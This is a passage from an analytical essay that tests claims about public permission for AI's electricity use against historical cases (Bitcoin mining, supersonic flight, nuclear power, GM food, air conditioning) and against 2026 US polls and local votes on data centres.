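Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, estimated how much mining added to other people's bills across upstate New York. They used the price of Bitcoin as an instrumental variable, because a higher price raises miners' demand for electricity but should not otherwise affect how much a household uses. The instrument was very strong, with an F statistic of about 700, compared with 7.9 for the highway plan used as an instrument in Watten and colleagues' study of data centres.

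Benetton and colleagues found that cryptocurrency mining cost households $204 million a year, or $88 each, and small businesses $92 million, or $168 each. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million more in revenue, which offset about 14% of those costs.

Most of this loss was a transfer to the owners of power stations, so it did not reduce social surplus. Benetton and colleagues estimate that producers gained at least $62 million, assuming they kept at least 15% of their extra revenue as profit. The true gain was probably much larger, because selling the same output at a higher price adds almost nothing to a power station's costs.

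Ripple, whose cryptocurrency does not need mining, helped to fund two of the three economists through a university programme. The company could benefit from a result that makes mining look bad, but the electricity data are public and other researchers can check the estimate.

Chinese provinces fix electricity prices, so prices could not rise when cryptocurrency miners arrived, and other businesses may have gone short of power instead. Benetton and colleagues compared inland cities with and without mines. After mining arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year, wages by 10% and local GDP by 8.2%. These estimates are surprisingly large, and miners chose these cities, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

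The same economists mention Nammo, a Norwegian ammunition maker that said in 2023 it could not expand because a data centre serving TikTok had taken the available power. The local utility served customers in the order they applied, which put Nammo in the same position as the foundry.

The benefit of mining is harder to measure. Jones, Goodkind and Berrens (2022), in *Economic estimation of Bitcoin mining’s climate damages*, compared the climate damage from each new coin with its market price. Between 2016 and 2021 the damage averaged 35 cents for every dollar of coins, which put Bitcoin between beef and petrol. The figure was 4 cents for gold, to which Bitcoin's supporters often compare the currency. In May 2020 the damage from a new coin reached 156% of its price.

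These results assume that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm. At $50 a tonne, the damage never exceeded the price of a coin. At the $190 that Muller used for data centres, the average damage would rise to about 67 cents per dollar.

The price of a coin is also a poor measure of its benefit to society. It may overstate the benefit because much of a speculator's gain comes from whoever buys the coin next. It may understate the benefit to someone who uses Bitcoin to get money past a corrupt government. AI does better on a loosely similar comparison that uses its users' surplus instead of market value. Its pollution damage is between 2% and 8% of that surplus, depending on how much electricity it uses.

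### Bans, and a change of method

China hosted 65% to 82% of the world's Bitcoin mining in the decade before 2021, when the government banned it. According to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, the government cited financial stability and energy conservation. The central government made the decision, so it is weak evidence about what the Chinese public would tolerate.

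China's national ban in 2021 did not end Bitcoin mining there. The country's measured share fell to zero but was back at 21% within months, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* attributes to covert operations. It was 14% in October 2025, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025). Many other miners moved abroad. Jones and colleagues note that the ban seems to have increased the share of Bitcoin's power that comes from fossil fuels, since miners in China had used a good deal of hydropower.

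New York passed its own moratorium in 2022. The New York State Senate's *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal* stopped the state for two years from issuing air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that directly supply a cryptocurrency mine. People often describe it as a ban on new mines, but a mine that bought its power from the grid could still open. The Congressional Research Service cites a state report on 11 mining operators that together needed about 7.7 TWh. They generated only 1.6 TWh of it on site, so the law could have affected at most about a fifth of their electricity.

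Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the moratorium was about to lapse with the required environmental study still unfinished nearly a year after its deadline. Greenidge, which mined Bitcoin beside its own gas-fired plant, had meanwhile sued over the state's refusal to renew its air permit. The court found that the state had not adequately justified the refusal, and Greenidge got its permit in November 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine* (2025).

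Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, took a different route. In September 2022 it replaced mining with a system that chooses who adds the next batch of transactions according to how much of the currency they have pledged, which they lose if they cheat. Ethereum predicted that this would cut its electricity use by 99.5%, and outside analyses have supported the prediction. Some of its miners moved to other networks, so the total saving was smaller. Ethereum now needed so little power that its users did not have to show the currency was worth the electricity. AI companies can only partly follow this route, because more efficient models tend to attract more use.

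Bitcoin kept proof-of-work mining and has continued to grow, although towns, a state and its largest host country had all tried to restrict the industry. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* put its consumption at 138 TWh a year, about 0.54% of the world's electricity. By December 2025 the rate had reached about 190 TWh a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. AI-focused data centres used less, about 155 TWh in 2025.

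Much Bitcoin mining went to places that welcomed it. In Texas, mines can earn money by agreeing to shut down when the grid is short of power, which they can do faster than most large customers. Critics object that miners get paid when other people's power costs the most. The Bitcoin case bears on Nadella's prediction because it shows that an industry can lose permission in one town and still find it in the next. If it can build almost anywhere, it needs only enough willing places.

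Bitcoin also illustrates a difficulty with premise 4, which is that a country cannot weigh an industry's benefits against its electricity use if the industry can block the measurement of that use. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, began an emergency survey of miners' electricity use. Mining companies sued, and by 1 March the agency had withdrawn the survey.

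### Supersonic airliners

A plane flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang called a sonic boom. In the 1960s the American government was paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner, and it wanted to know whether the public would put up with the noise. From February to July 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets fly over Oklahoma City, producing 1,253 booms.

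The city seemed likely to tolerate the booms, because a large air force base and an FAA centre were among its main employers. But the booms broke windows in its two tallest buildings, and thousands of residents complained. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center still found that most people thought they could learn to live with the booms, though by the end 27% said they could not.

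Nearly three quarters of the residents would have tolerated the booms, which could be read as public permission. But an airline network would have spread the booms across the whole country, and if a quarter of the people under its flight paths had objected, that would have been tens of millions of voters. The benefit would have gone mainly to the few passengers who could afford the fares.

Congress ended the funding in March 1971, by 215 votes to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. Besides noise, opponents worried about damage to the upper atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers, and economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson had come out against the project. Congress refused a subsidy, which is easier than prohibiting something that people already use. The votes were too close to attribute the result to any one objection.

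The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. By then the United States had no supersonic airliner of its own, so the ban mainly hurt the Anglo-French Concorde. Concorde flew across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, and its sonic booms fell on the sea. The technology and the benefit to each passenger were the same over land and water, but supersonic flight remained permitted over water because hardly anyone heard it there.

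In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to adopt a permanent noise standard by mid-2027. The argument for repeal is that engineers can now reduce the noise on the ground, not that faster flights have become more valuable. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test plane faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. NASA's X-59 research aircraft should produce a soft thump, and the agency plans to fly it over American communities and ask residents about the noise.

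The case supports premise 2, because voters' representatives and a regulator stopped the technology. It supports premise 3 more weakly. People who would never fly on the plane had little reason to accept the booms, but nobody tested whether cheaper tickets would have changed their minds.

### Nuclear power in Germany and France

Nuclear power is a test of whether a large, measurable benefit is enough to keep public acceptance when people fear the risk. Before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany's 17 reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity with very little air pollution. Within days, the government ordered eight of them to shut or stay shut. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won more votes than any other centre-left party in Baden-Württemberg's state election and went on to lead a government that conservatives had led for 58 years. In June the national parliament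 voted 513 to 79 to close all the reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly data on power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mainly because pollution from fossil fuels shortened people's lives. They concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

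A measured surplus therefore did not protect German nuclear power. One explanation is that people judge risks by more than the expected number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Laypeople gave weight to how catastrophic, unfamiliar and uncontrollable a danger seemed. Coal smoke kills more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, but its deaths can't be traced to a particular event.

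Defenders of the exit can reply that the public was not simply making a mistake. The risk estimate depends on rare accidents about which there is little evidence, and it may leave out things people reasonably care about, such as the waste their descendants will have to guard. This is a fair objection to treating social surplus as all that matters. But it is not a defense of premise 4, because it implies that people were right to decide on grounds other than measured surplus.

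France made the opposite choice about nuclear power. In 1974, after the first oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government launched a large reactor programme without a vote in parliament. Nuclear power has since supplied roughly two thirds to three quarters of French electricity. Opinion alone does not seem to explain the difference between France and Germany. In a 2008 European Union survey, 52% of French respondents and 46% of Germans supported nuclear energy.

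In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany and argued that political institutions largely determined what the protesters could achieve. The French government controlled both the planning system and the national electricity company, so it could build reactors over protesters' objections. In West Germany, state governments and courts had a say in licences, and opponents of a reactor at Wyhl occupied the site in 1975 and then won in court. The Greens later won seats in parliament through proportional representation.

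French reactors also faced some opposition. A new government abandoned a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after years of local resistance, and a 2015 law aimed to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, a target that parliament dropped in 2023. But fewer people and institutions in France could veto a reactor, so there were fewer ways for public distrust to lead to a closure.

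German opinion has also changed since the exit. By April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas expensive, 59% of Germans told the broadcaster ARD's pollsters that closing the last plants was wrong, but the plants closed anyway. Under Premise 2, the public can give or withdraw permission at any time, but withdrawing it can lead to decisions that are hard to reverse when opinion changes again.

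### Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have altered, often so that the plant resists insects or survives a weedkiller. They do not use an unusual amount of energy, but research on why Europeans rejected them tests premise 3 more directly than anything in the other cases.

In 1996 the European Union's Eurobarometer survey asked about a thousand people in each member country about six applications of biotechnology, from medicines to food. Respondents said whether each application was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), by George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues, reported that people supported an application only if they thought it was useful. They would accept some risk if they thought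 it was useful and had no moral objection. If they had moral doubts, they rejected it, however useful or safe it seemed.

Officials and companies had assumed that Europeans were exaggerating the risks of GM food and needed better information. In *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) used later Eurobarometer answers to test another explanation, that people rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it. Some respondents appeared to weigh risks against benefits. Others decided almost entirely on the benefit, so reassuring them about safety would not have won them over.

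This is good evidence for premise 3 as it applies to what people say. But the evidence is correlations from surveys, and the influence may run the other way. Someone may call GM food useless because she already dislikes it.

The benefits of GM crops went mostly to farmers and seed companies. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* and found that adopting the crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. European shoppers could see none of this on the shelf. The one prominent product that benefited shoppers was a clearly labelled GM tomato paste, which two British supermarket chains sold from 1996. It offered more for the money, and customers bought about 1.8 million cans. The shops withdrew it in 1999 as public hostility to all GM food grew, although the paste had not changed.

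Other events added to that hostility. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. This left many Europeans unwilling to trust officials about another new risk in their food. American soya arrived the same year with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not easily avoid the GM beans.

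Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new GM products, and in 2015 more than half of its member states opted out of growing GM crops. But Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed farm animals, and shops do not have to label the meat and milk from those animals. Consumers have withdrawn permission for the GM food they can see, but the low profile of GM feed has helped it stay in use, although invisible benefits are usually seen as an obstacle to public acceptance.

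### Air conditioning

Air conditioning has used more electricity than AI for decades. The IEA's 2018 report *The Future of Cooling* estimated that air conditioners and fans used just over 2,000 TWh in 2016, about a tenth of the world's electricity. That is roughly thirteen times what AI-focused data centres used in 2025 and four times what all data centres used that year.

Air conditioning also burdens other people. Everyone turns it on during the same hot afternoons, so utilities must build power stations and lines that stand idle for most of the year, and all customers pay for them. Most of the electricity comes from fossil fuels. By premise 1, air conditioning should need social permission as much as AI does, and it has that permission. Nearly nine in ten American homes have air conditioning, and no legislature required its makers to prove a social surplus first.

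Home air conditioning has saved many lives. In *Adapting to Climate Change*, Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016) studied deaths on hot days in the United States over the twentieth century. They found that the added risk of death on a very hot day fell by about 80% after 1960, and that the spread of home air conditioning explained essentially all of the decline. They estimated that extreme heat killed about 600 people a year after 1960, and would have killed about 3,600 without the decline in risk.

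The same study estimated the consumer surplus from home air conditioning in the United States at $85 billion to $185 billion, the present value of all future years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for generative AI was $172 billion in a single year. The methods differ greatly, since Barreca and colleagues inferred the value from households' electricity purchases and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used survey answers. Even so, it is hard to argue that air conditioning kept its social permission because its measured surplus was larger than AI's. The air conditioning estimate also appeared about half a century after most of the public had made up its mind about the technology.

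Air conditioning differs in that the person who decides to buy it also gets the benefit, pays the electricity bill and can switch it off. The harm to others is spread so thinly over the grid that no neighbour can trace it to one window unit. Only a few landlords and local authorities require approval for the purchase, and a politician who tried to forbid it would anger millions of voters. Unusually, the Swiss canton of Geneva requires owners to show a need before they install fixed cooling.

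Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, described part of this difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Using accident statistics, he estimated that people accept chosen risks about a thousand times greater than imposed ones that bring the same benefit. Other researchers have disputed his estimate and his method. But the distinction between chosen and imposed risks helps explain why a resident might run an air conditioner all summer and object to a data centre that uses the same kind of power.

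Users notice what a chatbot does for them, as they do with air conditioning. But unlike an air conditioner, a chatbot can run in somebody else's town, so its burdens, like those of Bitcoin mining, can fall on other people.

Governments have still regulated air conditioning, setting minimum efficiency standards and, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, phasing out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers found substitutes, and people kept using air conditioning. As with Ethereum and quieter supersonic planes, governments targeted the harm and did not ask whether the service should exist.

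### What the cases have in common

| Case | Cost to others | Benefit | Who could refuse | What happened | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, Plattsburgh | Bills up about $10 a month | Few local jobs | City council | No new mines for under a year | Supports 2 and 3 |
| Bitcoin mining, worldwide | Climate damage of 35% of coin value | Disputed | National and local governments | Moved and grew | Weakens 2 |
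| Supersonic airliners | Sonic booms | Time saved for a few passengers | Congress and the FAA | No American airliner; banned over land | Supports 2, partly 3 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Feared accidents, waste | 22% of electricity, cleaner air | States, courts and parliament | Closed by 2023 | Supports 2, weakens 4 |
| Nuclear power, France | Feared accidents, waste | Most of its electricity | Mainly the central government | Kept | Supports 2 only where opponents have a veto |
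| GM food, Europe | Feared harm to health and nature | Mostly to farmers | Ministers and supermarkets | Little grown; feed still imported | Supports 3 |
| Air conditioning | Higher peaks, emissions | Comfort and fewer deaths | Almost nobody | Kept | Supports 3, weakens 4 |

In the cases where a technology lost acceptance, people believed they were bearing a burden or risk for someone else's benefit. Cryptocurrency miners took their profits out of Plattsburgh, and the people who heard the sonic booms were not the ones flying. German nuclear power fits this pattern least well, because the people who feared the reactors also used their electricity. But they could not tell which part of their electricity was nuclear or easily notice the illnesses that cleaner air prevented.

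Public dislike stopped a technology only where some body could act on it. Plattsburgh owned its utility and German courts could stop a reactor, while the French protesters mostly faced a state that had already decided. This supports the earlier reading of social permission, in which "society" means whoever can influence a body with a veto. It also explains why the outcome for one technology varies so much from place to place. The premise that an unpopular use of energy cannot last is true of particular sites and some countries, but Bitcoin shows that it need not be true of an industry.

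Measured surplus played little part in any of the decisions. Plattsburgh's moratorium came five years before Benetton and colleagues published their estimate of the cost of mining. The studies of Germany's exit, GM crops and air conditioning also came after the public or its representatives had decided. Supersonic airliners are a partial exception, because economists argued about the value of the project before Congress voted, but they were arguing about a subsidy. People responded to the benefits they could see, or to the lack of them, which supports premise 3 but not premise 4.

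Several technologies regained or kept public acceptance by reducing the harm they did. Cryptocurrency mining in Plattsburgh became less threatening once the city could charge miners more. Ethereum cut its power use sharply, Concorde flew over water, and air conditioners got new refrigerants. None of these changes made the product more useful. Nadella usually proposes making AI benefit more people, and the GM surveys support that, but the historical cases give at least as much support to reducing the harm to neighbours.

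### The trouble with well-known failures

These cases are a biased sample, because people remember when a technology loses public acceptance and rarely notice when one keeps it. People looking for a lesson about permission will think of nuclear power and GM food, but few will think of tumble dryers or lifts, which, like AI, use electricity and have never been put to a public vote.

Studying only the technologies that lost public acceptance can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 technologies use a noticeable amount of energy, and that 10 of them lose public acceptance. Eight of those 10 had no visible benefit for most people, so a historian who studied only the failures would conclude that technologies without a visible benefit usually fail. But suppose that 60 of the 90 technologies that kept public acceptance had no visible benefit either. Then only eight of the 68 technologies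 without a visible benefit failed, or 12%, compared with two of the other 32, or 6%. A lack of visible benefit roughly doubles the risk in this example, but most technologies without one still keep public acceptance.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes made the same criticism of her own field in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan and concluded that suppressing trade unions helped economies grow. When Geddes looked at a much wider range of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship largely disappeared.

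Including air conditioning and Bitcoin's survival reduces the bias but does not remove it, because air conditioning is itself a famous example, chosen to make the opposite point. A fair test would list every new large use of electricity in some period, whatever became of it, and record how visible each one's benefits were and who could refuse it. Nobody appears to have done this, so how well Nadella's "lesson" holds is still a guess.

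The bias can also run in the other direction. Companies may quietly drop projects they expect the public to oppose, and abandoned plans leave less of a record than protests, so counting only technologies that reached the market would understate how often people refuse. Some technologies that appear to have kept public acceptance may also lose it later. Opponents occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl in 1975, and the German parliament voted 36 years later for the exit that closed the country's reactors. A study in 1990, when nuclear plants supplied a large part of West Germany's power, would have counted nuclear power among the technologies that kept public acceptance.

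## Whether support for data centres follows the benefits

Premise 3 of Nadella's argument is that the public tolerates AI's use of scarce electricity only if it sees enough benefit. American opinion in 2026 tests this premise better than the historical cases do, because pollsters were already measuring views of data centres when those views changed. The views changed quickly, mostly because people came to expect more harm near their homes.

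### What the polls asked

About 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre built near them, according to a Gallup survey of 2 to 18 March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. Forty-eight per cent were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while 20% were somewhat in favour and 7% strongly in favour. In a parallel question, 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby.

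Other polls found less opposition, including the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania and the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) at the University of Virginia. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked about data centres within three miles of respondents' homes. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* was published after the November elections.

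| Survey | When in 2026 | Opposed to a nearby data centre |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | January | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March | 49% |
| Gallup | March | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June to July | 61% |
| POLITICO | October | 50% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | 57% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the wording. Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people at almost the same time and got results 22 points apart. Gallup offered four answers, all for or against a data centre, whereas Annenberg included a neutral answer, which a quarter of people chose in the summer. The 70% therefore includes many people who lean against data centres but would choose a neutral answer if they had one.

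The evidence that opposition to data centres is rising is stronger than the evidence for how high it is. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months in Annenberg's surveys and by 22 points between January and October in POLITICO's. In Annenberg's summer survey, majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed.

### The vote of 3 November 2026

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided nearly 40 local measures on data centres that day. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Everywhere else, voters banned data centres or halted planned ones, and 77% of all votes went against development. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states but describes the same result. All ten Ohio cities and villages that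 voted on charter amendments backed by the Conserve Ohio campaign passed them, several with more than 70% of the vote.

Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised. The 77% is therefore not an estimate of national opinion, but the results do show that local opposition can become law, as premise 2 requires.

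Data centres also featured in statewide races. In Georgia, where their effect on bills had become a campaign issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction. Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also angry about the price of groceries and petrol.

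Groups linked to Leading the Future, a pro-AI fund that had set out to persuade Americans of AI's benefits, also spent millions of dollars on the elections, with little result. This is only weak evidence that publicity cannot win public tolerance without a visible benefit, because the groups spent money on candidates as well as on promoting AI.

### Opposition among people who use AI

If support followed AI's benefits, the people who use AI most should object least to data centres. In Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 adults, 29% of those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month expected it to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of those who had not used it. But the heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a data centre in their area (60% compared with 64%).

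The two groups contained roughly 450 and 280 people, so the true gap could be as large as 10 points, which is still much smaller than the 25-point gap in their views of AI. Annenberg also found that people's use of AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed data centres in the summer, so the earlier invented example of a chatbot user who votes against a data centre is typical.

Under premise 3, people must see a benefit, but seeing one need not be enough, so this finding does not refute it. The finding does undermine Nadella's usual remedy of making AI more useful to more people. Refuting the premise would require finding many people who tolerated data centres without seeing any benefit.

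Early in 2026, many Americans probably did not oppose data centres even though they expected little local benefit from them. In January, 25% thought data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 23% thought so of local tax revenue, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026). Those two groups must overlap a good deal, yet about half the country did not oppose a local data centre in Annenberg's spring survey. Some may have valued AI itself, but others had probably given the subject little thought.

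Their tolerance did not last until Pew's next survey, which ran from 20 July to 9 August, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*.

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January | August | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
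| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Beliefs about harm to the surroundings changed most, and the smallest changes were in the two areas where people had seen benefits. This suggests that many people tolerate a development by default until they expect it to hurt them. If it also brings no benefit, they have no reason to put up with the harm.

Expected local benefits have some influence on support for data centres. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey in which the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans about large projects near their homes. He found that expected jobs, growth, pollution and electricity prices each had about the same influence on support for a data centre, while expected quality of life had nearly three times as much.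 The quality-of-life result is hard to interpret, because saying that a data centre would make life worse may be little more than another way of opposing it.

Nearly two-thirds of Ansolabehere's respondents expected data centres to bring long-term jobs, and a similar share expected economic growth. But their average support for data centres was 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), lower than for car factories (0.57) and online retailers' warehouses (0.61).

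### Changing the offer

Surveys that vary a project's terms give better evidence than correlations. The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and $50,000 among those with household incomes above $150,000. About 22% would need more than $1 million.

A rebate of $10,000 for everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. An AI data centre of 100 megawatts costs about $4 billion at the lower of the IEA's figures, so the rebate would add about 6% to that. The rebate would be worth far more to residents than AI. The median user in the Stanford survey valued AI at $11.48 a month, which would take more than 70 years to add up to $10,000.

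People may have named a high price because they did not have to accept or refuse real money. Real offers can also backfire. In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (2026), Garimella, who has studied data centres for almost a year, draws on the journalist Jasmine Sun's reporting to argue that larger payments make residents suspect a catch. Residents may find a sum fairer when they propose it themselves than when a company they distrust offers it.

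AI rules may do more than money to win support for data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 57% wanted to keep out a proposed data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when AI safety rules were attached. The survey may overstate the effect, because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and few people will say in a survey that they are against "safety". But such rules would do nothing about noise, water or bills, so the drop suggests that some of the opposition is not about local harm.

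*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes a German conjoint experiment on data centres, a survey in which researchers randomly varied several features of a proposal to see which ones affected people's choices. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Reminding people of Germany's need for digital independence raised support only slightly.

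The German result fits premise 3 if people think a domestic operator will keep more of the benefit in the country, but it fits distrust of foreign companies equally well. It also shows that a finding about American opinion may not hold elsewhere, since most Americans have no foreign operator to object to.

### Competing explanations for the opposition

In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Opponents most often mentioned the use of resources. Half of them did so, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic harm such as higher bills. Two-thirds of supporters gave economic reasons, and 55% mentioned jobs. Few supporters mentioned what AI could do for them, so even they were mostly not thinking of the benefits Nadella has in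 mind.

Garimella argues that concern about bills can't be the real cause of opposition to data centres, because there is no good evidence that the centres raised electricity prices much before the end of 2024. But opinion turned against them in 2026, after capacity charges in PJM had risen sharply, and people may also be reacting to price rises they expect. One Gallup result supports his doubt, however. Americans who worried about energy costs and supply were only 8 points more likely to oppose a data centre than those who did not, while the gap for worry about the environment was 26 points.

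Distrust is another explanation. Sun found that residents dismissed companies' promises about cooling, jobs or taxes without disputing the details. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centres by stance, then grouped the arguments against. Resource use made up 43% of those arguments, and complaints about how companies and officials choose sites, including their secrecy, made up 34%. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about water or bills as opposed, which inflates the total opposition. The 34% is still notable, because a company could be less secretive without making AI any more useful.

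Some researchers think opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. The institute concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. The think tank ITIF and the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults in August, and Public First's Seb Wride also attributes the opposition to growing concern about AI in general (ITIF, 2026).

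Annenberg's results contradict part of this. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Growing fear of AI therefore cannot explain the rise in opposition. A steady dislike of AI might still explain it if more people came to see opposing data centres as a way to act on that dislike. That explanation would also reconcile the Virginia experiment with Ansolabehere's conclusion, from his November 2025 survey, that people judged data centres much as they judged other industrial projects.

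Garimella says that for twenty years people had no means of resisting what technology companies did to their lives, but that the companies now need land and permits, which local voters can refuse.

### Local gains that win little support

Data centres may benefit the places that host them. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,100 American counties from 1995 to 2020. Companies tend to build data centres where growth is likely anyway, so a simple comparison of counties would overstate their benefits.

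The economists therefore used a shift-share design, which combines each county's historical exposure to an industry with the industry's growth elsewhere. They measured exposure by a county's distance from long-haul fibre-optic connections and by its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. They multiplied these measures by the growth of data-centre revenue in China and in other foreign countries, which no single American county could have influenced.

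The table shows their estimates of what happens to a county when its cumulative data-centre revenue is about 2.7 times as large (one unit on their logarithmic scale). The last column compares counties only with others in the same state.

| Outcome, 1995 to 2020 | Main estimate | Within the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.9% | +2.6%, could be chance |
| Number of tax returns | +5.9% | +4.2% |
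| Total wages | +5.9% | +5.6% |
| Total income | +8.2% | +6.7% |
| House prices, as a share of their 1995 level | +17.7 points | +13.6 points |
| Electricity price | +0.009 | +0.001, could be chance |

The electricity figure appears to be in dollars per kWh, which would make the increase 0.9 cents, or more than 8% of the 2020 price. The paper labels it an approximate percentage change, which would make the increase 0.9%. But the paper also gives the average county's change over the 25 years as 0.038, which would mean 3.8% under that label, whereas American electricity prices rose by about half, from roughly 7 to 10.6 cents per kWh.

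The effect almost disappears in comparisons within states, perhaps because utilities and their regulators spread costs across a state. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared counties whose utilities serve a small area and found a rise of about 5% after a data centre opened, though they warn that this figure does not apply everywhere.

In another version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues measured exposure differently, based partly on where the terrain made long-distance cable routes cheap to build. They again found gains in employment and income, along with higher house prices and more water taken for public supply. Electricity prices also rose, but later.

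One reason these gains have not won support is that hardly any of the extra jobs are in data centres. Leaving out data-processing jobs reduces the employment effect only from 3.9% to 3.8%. A resident can't tell that a restaurant job exists because of a data centre several miles away, but she can see how few people work in the data centre itself. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects data centres to bring 150 to 200 jobs, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*.

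The gains may also go largely to newcomers. In the main estimate, wages and the number of tax returns both rise by 5.9%, so wages per return do not rise. Within states, wages per return rise by about 1.4%. A county with more people has a larger economy, but existing residents may mainly notice the traffic, which some of the opponents Gallup surveyed gave as a reason for opposing data centres.

Higher house prices help owners who sell and hurt renters and first-time buyers. An owner who stays put gains wealth on paper and may pay more property tax. Much of the price rise transfers wealth between residents without adding to social surplus.

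Finally, the data end in 2020, before companies began building the very large sites that dominate today's disputes. Estimates from individual studies are also still changing, so town councils have no settled figure to give voters. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright found that private employment rose by 4% to 5% in counties that gained their first large data centre, but Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026) notes that they have revised earlier findings on jobs, wages and house prices after enlarging their sample.

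### Benefits everywhere and costs in one town

AI's users live all over the world, while the noise, the power lines and part of the cost fall on the host town. Support should therefore be lower for a nearby data centre than for data centres in general. A July memo from America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, reports that support exceeded opposition by 9 points for data centres in general, but that 44% of people opposed them in their own community and 35% were in favour.

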